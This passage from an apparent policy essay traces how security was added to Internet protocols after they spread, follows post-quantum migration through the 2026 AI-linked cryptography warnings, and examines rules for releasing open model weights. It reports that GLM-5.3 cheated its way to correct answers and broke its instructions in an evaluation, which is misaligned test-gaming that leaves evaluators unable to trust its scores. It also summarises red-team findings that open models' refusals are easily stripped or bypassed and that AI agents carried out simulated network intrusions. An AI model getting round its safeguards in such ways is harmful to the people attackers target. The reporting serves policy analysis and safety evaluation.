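Anyone estimating *h* has to look at a particular action. This is sometimes fairly easy. The White House had a schedule for its MIRV tests, so Laird had good reason to think that a test ban might not survive a long negotiation. It was much harder in 1945, when American estimates of how long the atomic monopoly would last ranged from three or four years to about twenty.

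Small errors in estimating *h* can also change the decision. In the example where evidence reveals 60 per cent of real dangers, waiting is better if *h* is 5 per cent, but acting is better if it is 10 per cent. For most proposed rules on AI, nobody has evidence precise enough to distinguish between those two figures.

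## 1981 to 2026: adding security to Internet protocols after they had spread

In the 1980s, engineers wrote many of the protocols, or rules, that computers still use to exchange messages over the Internet. Computers following these protocols mostly accepted what other computers sent without verifying it. By the time engineers had designed protections, millions of machines were using the original protocols, and engineers still haven't finished adding the protections. The delay mostly made security harder to add, but not impossible. Secrecy is the exception, because someone who records an encrypted message today may be able to read it when the encryption fails, and no later upgrade can protect that recording.

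### What the early protocols trusted

The Internet's mail protocol, first published in 1981, relies on the sending computer to state who a message is from. The receiving computer had no way to check this, so anyone could send mail in a bank's name.

The Domain Name System (DNS), which dates from 1983, turns names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. A computer that asked for an address accepted the first reply that seemed to come from the right server and carried the right identification number. There were only 65,536 possible numbers and the replies were unsigned, so an attacker who guessed the number and replied first could send people to a fake site. In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky showed how to repeat the guess until it worked, often within minutes. Software companies quickly released a patch that made guessing much harder but left the replies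 unsigned.

Routing had a similar weakness. Under the Border Gateway Protocol of 1989, each network announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach, and the neighbours pass the claim on. In February 2008 Pakistan's government ordered Internet providers to block YouTube. Pakistan Telecom blocked it by announcing a false route to some of YouTube's addresses, and the announcement leaked abroad. Networks use the route that covers the narrowest range of addresses, and the false route covered a narrower range than YouTube's own, so much of the world lost access to YouTube for about two hours.

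### Why the designers left security out

David Clark, who had led work on the Internet's design, explained its priorities in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols* (1988). DARPA was the US military research agency that paid for the work. The main goal was to connect networks that already existed. Clark listed seven further goals in order of importance:

1. Communication should continue when parts of the network fail.
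2. The Internet should support several types of service.
3. It should work over many kinds of network.
4. Different organisations should be able to manage their own parts.
5. It should be cost-effective.
6. Attaching a new computer should take little effort.
7. It should be possible to account for the resources people use.

Clark's list of design goals for the Internet does not include protection against forgery or eavesdropping. He explained that survival came first and accountability last because the network was meant for military use, and that designers of a commercial network would have reversed that order.

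Encryption was also hard to use. Public-key cryptography lets strangers communicate secretly and sign messages without first sharing a key, but researchers published the idea only in 1976, and it was slow on the computers of the time. Vint Cerf, one of the Internet's main designers, has said that he worked with the National Security Agency (NSA) on a secure version of the Internet in the 1970s but could not share the classified technology with his colleagues. Until 1996 the US government classed most encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it.

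There was little pressure to overcome these obstacles while most users were universities, military sites and contractors. In November 1988, three months after Clark's paper appeared, a student's self-copying program disabled perhaps a tenth of the computers on the Internet.

By then it was already difficult to change everyone's software at the same time. Administrators had moved the Internet's predecessor to new protocols on a single date, 1 January 1983, when it had only a few hundred computers. By the end of 1992 the Internet had more than a million, and nobody had authority over all their owners. A coordinated switch was no longer possible by the time the need for one was clear, much as Collingridge's dilemma predicts.

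### Signing names, routes and mail

Engineers published the first standard for signed DNS answers, called DNSSEC, in 1997, and replaced it in 2005 because it was impractical on a large scale. A computer checks a signed answer by following a chain of signatures up to the root, the top of the naming system, which operators did not sign until July 2010. By 2024, roughly a third of Internet users relied on servers that checked signatures, according to measurements by APNIC, the address registry for the Asia-Pacific region. Fewer than one in ten .com names had signatures.

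Since 2011 the organisations that hand out Internet addresses have offered certificates for routing, through the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI). The holder of a block of addresses signs a record naming the network that may announce it, and other networks can reject announcements that conflict with the record. By May 2024 these records covered more than half of the routes for the older and still most common type of Internet address, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). But the records confirm only which network a route leads to, so an attacker can still falsely claim to be on the path to that network. Very few networks have adopted a 2017 standard for signing the whole path.

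Email required three security additions. Since 2006 the owner of a domain has been able to list the servers allowed to send its mail (SPF), and since 2007 to have the messages signed (DKIM). DMARC, added in 2012, lets the owner tell receivers what to do with mail that fails these checks. Many owners ignored these systems until February 2024, when Google and Yahoo began requiring all three from bulk senders. Google reported that unauthenticated messages to Gmail users fell by 65 per cent that year. The checks confirm which domain sent a message but not whether its owner is honest, so a criminal can register a name that resembles a bank's and pass all three.

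### Why early adopters gain little

Signing a domain protects a lookup only if the user's server checks the signature. If a tenth of domains are signed and a tenth of users have servers that check, about one lookup in a hundred is protected, assuming the two are unrelated. Early adopters still bear the full expense and effort of signing or checking.

They also risk breaking working services. In January 2012 NASA made a signing error, and its site became unreachable for customers of Comcast, a large American Internet provider that had recently started checking signatures. Some customers accused Comcast of blocking NASA. People whose providers did not check signatures were unaffected. In September 2021 a mistake by the messaging company Slack while trying to sign its domain cut off some of its users for up to a day.

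Routing has the same problem, but a few very large networks carry much of the traffic between smaller ones. When a large network rejects false routes, it protects customers that have taken no security measures themselves. Google and Yahoo have similar power over mail because they run so many people's inboxes.

A government can also use its purchasing power to spread security protocols. Cloudflare's *The White House's post-quantum executive order is an important milestone* credits federal leadership and purchasing with helping to spread both RPKI and DNSSEC. Cloudflare sells security services and may benefit from such policies. The small share of .com names signed with DNSSEC suggests that federal purchasing did little to spread it outside government.

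### How web encryption succeeded

HTTPS encrypts the connection between a browser and a website and uses a certificate to check that the site is genuine. Netscape, an early browser company, released the encryption behind it in 1995, but for many years most sites used it only for payments and passwords, if at all. Certificates cost money, and site owners had to install and renew them by hand.

According to *Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025), the revelation of American mass surveillance in 2013 started the widespread adoption of web encryption. Newer methods based on elliptic curves also made encryption faster. Cloudflare began offering customers free certificates in 2014. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit organisation, opened to the public in December 2015 and issued free certificates that software could install and renew automatically.

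Browser companies then discouraged websites from going unencrypted. In 2017 Google's Chrome started marking unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or card numbers as "Not secure", and in July 2018 it extended the warning to all unencrypted pages. By Google's figures, Chrome users loaded between 30 and 45 per cent of pages over HTTPS in 2015, and between 95 and 99 per cent by about 2020.

Each site could also benefit without waiting for others, because browsers had supported HTTPS for years. A site that installed a certificate could protect all its visitors the same day, which a domain owner who adopts DNSSEC cannot do. Free certificates might have achieved much less if visitors had first needed to install new software.

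Even so, HTTPS took about 25 years to become nearly universal. Millions of people sent private information over unencrypted connections in the meantime.

### Would early security have killed the Internet?

Defenders of the original designers argue that strong security would have slowed the Internet's growth or prevented it altogether. There is good evidence that it would have slowed growth. Mandatory encryption would have required export licences, more powerful computers and some organisation to vouch for everyone's identity. Privacy Enhanced Mail, a 1993 standard for encrypting and signing messages, depended on a single worldwide hierarchy of such organisations, and few people used it. Making computers harder to attach would also have conflicted with one of Clark's goals. It is impossible to test whether strong security would have prevented the Internet's growth altogether, but a less demanding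 rival could well have overtaken it.

The size limit on early DNS messages is a weaker argument against leaving room for security later. The original DNS normally limited a message to 512 bytes, which was often too small for a signed answer. The limit made sense in 1983 because some networks could not reliably deliver much more, but the designers could have included a way for two computers to agree on larger messages. Engineers added one in 1999, then found that some equipment already in use discarded the larger messages.

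In this case, people had some idea early on which kinds of flexibility would be worth building in, contrary to Croy's objection to Collingridge that nobody can tell. Digital signatures had been public for several years by 1983, though they were too slow for everyday use. A modest provision for adding them later would have been far less burdensome than compulsory encryption, and the people now writing identity standards for AI agents have a similar choice.

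Much of the encryption added to the Internet since the 1990s may have to be replaced, so engineers need to be able to replace an encryption method without rebuilding everything around it. They call this ability "crypto-agility".

### Messages recorded today

Most Internet encryption relies on RSA or elliptic curves to set up secret keys and check identities. Both depend on mathematical problems that ordinary computers are thought unable to solve in a practical time. A sufficiently large quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to do certain calculations much faster, could solve them, but no publicly known machine is large or reliable enough. *Post-quantum cryptography* uses different problems, meant to be too hard for both types of computer.

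CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* describes how intelligence agencies collect encrypted data they cannot yet read, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later". A quantum computer could later let them decrypt it. TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries* (2026) points out that a classified message intercepted now could still be worth reading in ten years, whatever happens to the network in the meantime.

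The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed the resulting deadline as an inequality. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the years needed to migrate to new encryption, and *z* the years until someone can break the old encryption. Some data will be exposed if

*x* + *y* > *z*.

This is because an organisation keeps sending messages under the old encryption until it finishes migrating. A message sent *t* years from now has to stay secret until year *t* + *x*. If that is later than *z*, anyone who recorded the message can read it while it still has to be secret.

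The US government's schedule gives realistic values for *y*. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that federal agencies must move their most important systems to post-quantum key exchange by the end of 2030, and most of the rest by 2035. Those deadlines are about four and nine years from December 2026. The following table assumes, for illustration, that the old encryption will be broken in 12 years.

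| Years of secrecy needed (*x*) | Years to migrate (*y*) | *x* + *y* | Recorded messages exposed if *z* = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | None |
| 10 | 4 | 14 | Those from the last two years before migration ends |
| 10 | 9 | 19 | Those from the last seven years before migration ends |
| 15 | 4 | 19 | All those sent before migration ends, and those from the past three years |

In the last row, even an organisation that migrated overnight would be too late to protect some of its messages, because *x* is greater than *z*. Faster migration can only reduce the number of further messages at risk.

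Replacing the methods that check identities is less urgent for most systems. An attacker who learns to forge signatures in 2038 cannot impersonate a website in 2026, so *x* is effectively zero and the organisation only has to migrate before the old method fails. The agencies therefore have until the end of 2031 to replace signatures in their most important systems, a year longer than for key exchange.

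### A deadline that kept moving

Nobody knows *z*, but several experts and organisations shortened their estimates in 2026. The NSA's target for completing the migration had been 2035, according to OODA Loop's *NSA sets 2035 post-quantum cryptography deadline; Joint Advisories with CISA and FBI* (2022). In the spring of 2026, Google announced a much better quantum method of breaking elliptic-curve cryptography. According to Cloudflare, Google kept the method secret and published a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that someone has a solution without revealing it. The same day, the company Oratomic estimated that breaking P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, would take roughly 10,000 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline* reports that Cloudflare then set a 2029 target for completing its own migration.

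Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's encryption software, wrote in *A Cryptography Engineer’s Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines* that these results had persuaded him that the change was more urgent than he had thought a few months earlier. The results reduced the size of the machine that an attacker would need, but somebody still had to build it.

Migration also sped up. Patton and Schwabe put the post-quantum encrypted share of human web traffic to Cloudflare at over 35 per cent in 2025. It had passed 65 per cent by the spring of 2026, and by December it was 73 per cent of browser connections, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears*. Most of this required only a few companies to act, because they make the browsers and run the servers that browsers connect to. Users got the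 change in ordinary software updates, even though a typical post-quantum key exchange takes 2,272 bytes instead of 64.

Only 18 per cent of origin servers, the websites' own machines behind Cloudflare's servers, supported post-quantum encryption. Thousands of separate organisations run them, and hospitals, airlines and factories often replace equipment slowly. A visitor's connection may therefore have post-quantum protection as far as Cloudflare but not from there to the origin server.

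### Anthropic's finding of 30 November

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers about the mathematics behind post-quantum encryption. It had used its own unreleased Claude AI models for the work. One paper described a quantum attack on problems related to ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the main post-quantum standards that NIST had published in 2024. The security of both standards depends on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions.

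The attack beats earlier methods only when the encryption keys are far larger than those in use. At normal sizes it is much slower than existing attacks, which are themselves impractical. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) says the attack would take longer than the life of the galaxy, on quantum computers that do not exist. Anthropic still recommended both standards, but according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), it also said that the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, the more efficient type that both standards use. The other three papers increased its confidence in the unstructured type.

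The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, advised organisations to continue migrating, because a quantum computer could break the old encryption with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* adds that the group expected improvements to the attack soon. The group also recommended combining methods based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both, and asked NIST to standardise more alternatives. These are sensible precautions because the new encryption may have weaknesses that nobody has yet found, and may someday need replacing too.

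### The statements of 2 December

Two days later, the NSA announced that leading AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries" affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in current use. ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) quotes the agency calling these discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat". A US official said the warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic had just published, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

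The NSA told operators of national security systems to list everywhere they used cryptography and to isolate and monitor anything they could not fix immediately. Constantin reports in *Prince* (2026) that operators were to flag all elliptic curves except two of the larger ones, P-384 and P-521, along with some older methods. The NSA did not say that anyone had broken an algorithm, and it withheld the names of the companies and the details of what they had found.

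The same day, the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a calmer joint statement. After assessing the discoveries with the companies, they concluded that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* notes that the agencies still wanted faster upgrades because they expected criminals and hostile states to obtain similar AI capabilities. The two statements are compatible if the threat is serious but still limited, or some way off.

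That night Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle jointly urged organisations to adopt NIST's post-quantum standards as soon as possible. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, confirmed that the company had been "briefed on something" but said he could not yet give all the details. He added that the researchers had given the industry time to act before any methods became public. The Straits Times' *‘Do not ignore this’* reports that he told people to assume anything using RSA or elliptic curves was vulnerable.

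According to Constantin, Valsorda drew the narrower conclusion from the NSA's list that P-256 and another common curve, Curve25519, were probably broken or much weaker than experts had believed. Valsorda thought the attack probably worked on ordinary computers, and he considered RSA and P-384 temporarily acceptable. The NSA has not confirmed his conclusion, and his view of RSA conflicts with Prince's advice.

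If Valsorda is right, *z* for those curves could be close to zero. Someone with the method could then read years of recorded web traffic, and organisations could do nothing to protect it. Connections that already combined Curve25519 with ML-KEM would remain secret as long as ML-KEM was not broken. If he is wrong, the older estimates based on quantum computers may still apply. Outsiders cannot tell whether he is right, because the evidence is secret.

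Mallory Knodel, by contrast, argued in *How to Respond* (2026) that there was plenty of time to continue the migration, and criticised the rumours that preceded Anthropic's papers. Her argument is persuasive for Anthropic's finding, which outside cryptographers could examine, but less so for the undisclosed discoveries, because nobody outside the briefings, including Knodel, could judge how serious they were.

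A call to hurry based on undisclosed evidence deserves some of the suspicion due to a call to wait with no stated standard for enough evidence. But here the recommended action did not depend on the undisclosed evidence. In June the government had ordered its agencies to migrate, and public research on quantum computers already justified migrating data that had to stay secret for a long time. If the discoveries turn out to be minor, organisations that followed the advice will mainly have spent money sooner, at some risk of hasty mistakes.

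On 3 December Cloudflare (2026) brought its own deadline forward again, from 2029 to 2027.

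## 2019 to 2026: rules for releasing model weights

Better safeguards cannot protect copies of a model that people have already downloaded, just as better encryption cannot protect messages that someone has already recorded. A rule about releasing weights therefore has to apply before the first download. Developers and governments have tried several such rules since 2019.

### Why release is final

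When people use a closed model, their requests go to servers that the developer controls. The developer can screen requests and answers, watch for suspicious use, ban customers, add safeguards as new weaknesses appear and, if necessary, withdraw the model. These controls depend on software and staff outside the model, so someone who downloads the weights can run it without them, on computers that the developer cannot see.

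Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and this training remains in the weights when they are released. But *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that people with the weights can often reverse it easily. AISI's testers met few refusals anyway, and got round them with little effort.

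Other tests of open models gave similar results. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, September 2026) examined GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and so has a commercial interest in the findings, but AISI has no such interest.

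Withdrawing a model after release does little good. People discovered that Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator, could produce sexual images of children. Its publisher eventually took it down, but Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* notes that the model still circulates widely.

The size of the largest models slows their spread a little. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes, far too much for a home computer to run. Most users therefore depend on a hosting company, which can apply its own safeguards. But a well-funded criminal group or a government can rent or buy the machines needed to run the model itself.

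### What developers can do before release

A developer can keep dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. In August 2025 researchers at EleutherAI (a non-profit AI laboratory), AISI and other institutions reported testing this idea by training several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They trained some on ordinary data and others on data that had passed through automatic filters to remove text relevant to biological threats. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training. The models trained on filtered data showed little knowledge of the removed subjects and did as well as the others on unrelated tests.

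The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) of relevant text. By their measure, the filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added only after training. However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information if a person or a search tool supplied it in a request. The models were also far smaller than the frontier models of 2026.

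Filtering training data is probably less useful against cyberattacks, because much of the data that helps an attacker also teaches a model to write and repair software. Z.ai says GLM-5.3 is a general-purpose coding model that gained its cyber abilities through longer and more varied training, according to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*.

Before release, developers can also test what a model can do without its safeguards. Ordinary safety tests measure how often a model refuses, so they reveal little about a model that strangers can alter. OpenAI did this more demanding kind of test on gpt-oss, the open-weight models it published in August 2025. Acting as attackers, its researchers trained the larger version, which has about 120 billion parameters, to stop refusing and to become as capable as possible at biological and cyber tasks.

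OpenAI compared the altered model's results with a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or law requires stronger safeguards. The model mostly scored below o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, which had not reached the company's "High" threshold. It was slightly better at biology than other companies' open models. OpenAI concluded that publishing the weights would add little danger.

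Such a test can only estimate the worst case, because people may keep improving an open model for years with methods the testers did not have. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, which it had released about two months earlier. On ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent in a government test, and Z.ai reported 54 per cent for GLM-5.3. Few outsiders could afford as much extra training as Z.ai, but the comparison shows how much extra training can change a model's abilities.

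### GPT-2 and the American decision to monitor

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several plausible paragraphs of English. The company worried that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it published only a version about a twelfth of the full size. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model of 1.5 billion parameters in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

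Releasing GPT-2 in stages preserved some of OpenAI's options, since the company could have stopped before any of the later versions. But others didn't have to wait, and in August two recent graduates published their own model of the same size as the full version, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. From then on, OpenAI was withholding something people could get elsewhere. The fears about GPT-2 were probably exaggerated, but acting on them delayed the full release by only nine months.

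President Biden's executive order of October 2023 called for a study of powerful models with widely available weights. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, found too little evidence either to restrict such models or to rule out restricting them later. It advised the government to monitor them and prepare to act. It considered the important measure to be *marginal risk*, the danger that open weights add beyond that already posed by closed models, search engines and other tools.

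The agency's request for evidence was more serious than the cigarette companies' had been, because it explained what the government should measure and who should measure it. But the agency set no date for a decision and left later officials to choose the threshold for action. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also in the Commerce Department, now tests open models from China, but the 2024 decision attached no consequence to any particular result. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models for cyber risk reportedly do not cover open models.

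### Chinese companies take the lead

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that performed almost as well as leading American ones. According to DT Next's *AI Hegemony*, Chinese companies published dozens more open models in the following months, and these made up a significant share of AI use worldwide by the end of the year. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) concluded that Chinese open-weight language models seemed to have caught up with foreign ones or even overtaken them.

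The practice of testing before release spread more slowly. OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in July 2025 to run more safety tests, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, pointed out that the company could not take the weights back once they were out. When DeepSeek published V3.2 that December, Transformer found no mention of safety tests in the model's documentation. DeepSeek may have run some without reporting them, but users could not find out whether anyone had tested the model. Transformer thought V3.2 was unlikely to be dangerous.

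### The dispute of July 2026

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that within a day K3 had replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a well-known coding leaderboard. On 17 July President Xi Jinping urged a conference in Shanghai to encourage open source.

The Trump administration was considering action against open models. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) that the options included sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of stealing American research through *distillation*, or training one model on another's answers.

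On 22 July 2026, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that both companies favoured greater scrutiny. Critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, warned of regulatory capture, in which rules meant to protect the public mainly protect large companies from competitors.

Two days later OpenAI nevertheless signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia signed too. PPC Land counted 77 organisations at first, and the list later grew to more than 200. Many sell chips, cloud computing or products built on open models, so they had a commercial interest in the outcome. Anthropic, on the other side, also had one.

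The letter argues that open weights let universities and small companies use advanced AI without training their own or paying the highest prices. Customers can also keep their data on their own machines and avoid depending on a single supplier. AISI agrees about many of these benefits and adds that some safety research, including its own, requires access to weights. In AISI's tests, open models were also cheaper to run, which helps attackers as well as legitimate users. A long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

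The signatories also believe that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. A good example came that month, when OpenAI's closed agents broke into Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. The law firm Mishcon de Reya argues that this counts against relying on closed models for safety. But Papadatos, of the AI safety organisation SaferAI, objects in a quote in The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

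On 27 July Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He said the company had never called for a ban on open weights, and that models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He wanted governments to require safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

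Amodei disputed the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He was most worried about biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a defence would take years. The letter's software examples do not answer this concern, because companies can often fix software within days and send the fix to users automatically, but cannot protect people from a virus that way.

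Both sides accept that release is irreversible. The letter says that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control". It also supports testing, but calls for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". If governments demand proof of actual harm before they restrict a model, that proof will usually come after the model has spread. Amodei would let them act on a test result, which is weaker evidence but is available while they can still prevent the release.

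The same test would affect open and closed models differently. A closed model could pass with the help of safeguards on its developer's servers, but an open model would have to be safe without them. Amodei leaves the question of whether open models are riskier to the tests. The fear of regulatory capture is reasonable even if the rule is justified, because the rule could keep an open model off the market while a closed model with the same abilities remained on sale.

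### A notice period of four to seven months

Open models lag behind closed ones, so defenders can see in advance what anyone will soon be able to download. In July 2026, AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months for cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

AISI based its estimate on two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it only matched Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI gave the network results less weight because it had fewer of them. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found an average lag of four months in general ability since January 2026.

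On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that could build complete, sophisticated cyberattacks without help. It was the first model to finish "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. AISI reported that a later version finished it in 6 of 10.

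Adding four to seven months to 7 April puts the date when open models would catch up between 7 August and 7 November 2026. The older gap puts it between October 2026 and February 2027. AISI cautioned that its figures were not a prediction of when, or whether, open models would match the unusually large jump in April.

The estimate can also be used to roughly calculate *h*, the chance that an action becomes impossible during a wait. Suppose a comparable open model is equally likely to appear at any time between the fourth month and the seventh. A government that takes six months to write a rule then has a two-thirds chance of being too late to keep this ability out of open models. In the earlier example of a danger with a 20 per cent chance, waiting for perfect evidence was worthwhile only if *h* was below 44 per cent. Here *h* passes that level after about five months and ten days. A late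 rule could still cover more capable models.

### Did open models catch up on time?

Kimi K3 was the first open model to finish AISI's simulated attack. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, found that it succeeded in 1 of 10 attempts and completed 17 steps on average. But it was much worse at writing attack programs. In 41 tasks, it never achieved the most serious result, running arbitrary code on the target, which the best closed models achieved in 20. Moonshot later published the model's weights under its own licence, according to TechInformed.

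The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a reason for this weakness. An American official had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's servers block requests for advanced cyberattacks, so answers copied from its models would include few examples of such attacks. If this is correct, safeguards on a closed model also make its most dangerous skills harder to copy.

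Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for about two weeks to finish safety checks. According to a post reproduced in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, GLM-5.3's claimed score on ExploitBench was 54.4 per cent, close to the 57.2 per cent Mythos Preview scored in CAISI's tests. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* that GLM-5.3 also came close to Mythos Preview at building attacks in Anthropic's own tests in September.

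Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a broader measure and got a different result. On an index combining many tests, GLM-5.3 performed as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, that would be January or February, before Mythos Preview existed.

Cheating may also have affected some scores. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular in which GLM-5.3 carried out multi-stage attacks but broke its instructions in a separate evaluation.

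AISI's notice period was therefore about right for building attack programs, where an open model came close to Mythos Preview after roughly five months. It is less clear whether open models had matched the full range of Mythos Preview's cyber abilities by 7 November. That month the testing company Vals reported that a DeepSeek model had achieved 73 per cent of the objectives in two simulated break-ins, compared with 81 per cent for a restricted OpenAI model. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's model. But the OpenAI model was newer than Mythos Preview, and the tests were different.

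### Whether the predicted harm followed

Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter about open models, argued in early October that the warnings had been exaggerated. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for more than a month, and there was little evidence that much had changed. He thought the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos had been open from April. Later that month, software companies disclosed so many critical flaws that people began calling the month "Black October".

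In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted that he was nervous about it and that "fine" might have been the wrong word. His newsletter had signed the July letter, so he was not neutral, but he was unusually willing to re-examine his prediction.

The disclosures do not settle the argument. A disclosed flaw is often one that a defender found first, and defenders were using closed models to look for flaws. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Finding a flaw is also only part of an attack. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to make a website that could steal files from the computers of visitors using Firefox. As Lambert points out, a criminal would still have to get people to visit it.

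Closed models moved further ahead on 1 December, when AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a much better protected simulated network in every completed run. AISI had not planted a route for them to find. However, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists conditions that made the task easier: OpenAI's safeguards were off, no human defenders were watching, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

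AISI measures the lag from one release to another, so the count starts on 3 September, when OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. If the lag of four to seven months holds, a comparable open model will appear between early January and early April 2027. Defenders who learned of the danger from AISI's announcement had only one to four months left before then. Testing models before release and publishing the results promptly would give defenders more warning.

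### DeepSeek's three tiers

On 3 December DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on severe risks from its models. 刘 (2026) describes the policy in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over AI. DeepSeek assesses the risks of publishing a model's weights separately from the risks of letting people use the model through its website. Before publishing any weights, it will test the model in all four areas without the safeguards that run on its servers.

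In each area, DeepSeek places a new model in one of three tiers by comparing it with existing models. ITHome also summarises the rules.

| Tier | How capable the model is | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the best open-weight model | It passes the applicable safety assessments |
| L2 | At least as capable as the best open-weight model, but below the global frontier | DeepSeek checks it against its limits on acceptable risk, applies strict safeguards, considers a staged release and obtains approval |
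| L3 | At or above the global frontier | DeepSeek must show that the remaining risk is well within its limits, and record this internally |

A committee of at least seven people must approve publication at L2 and above. Its members come from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it can invite outside experts. This was a considerable change from a year earlier, when DeepSeek released V3.2 without reporting any safety tests. But the company still judges its own models, and 刘 notes that nobody yet knows whether AI companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit.

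The tiers also move as other companies release models. Suppose DeepSeek has a finished but unpublished model that scores 58 out of 100 on a cyber test. All the scores in this table are invented.

| Event | Best open-weight score | Best closed score | Tier of DeepSeek's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek finishes its model | 50 | 80 | L2 |
| A competitor publishes weights that score 54 | 54 | 80 | L2 |
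| Another competitor publishes weights that score 60 | 60 | 80 | L1 |

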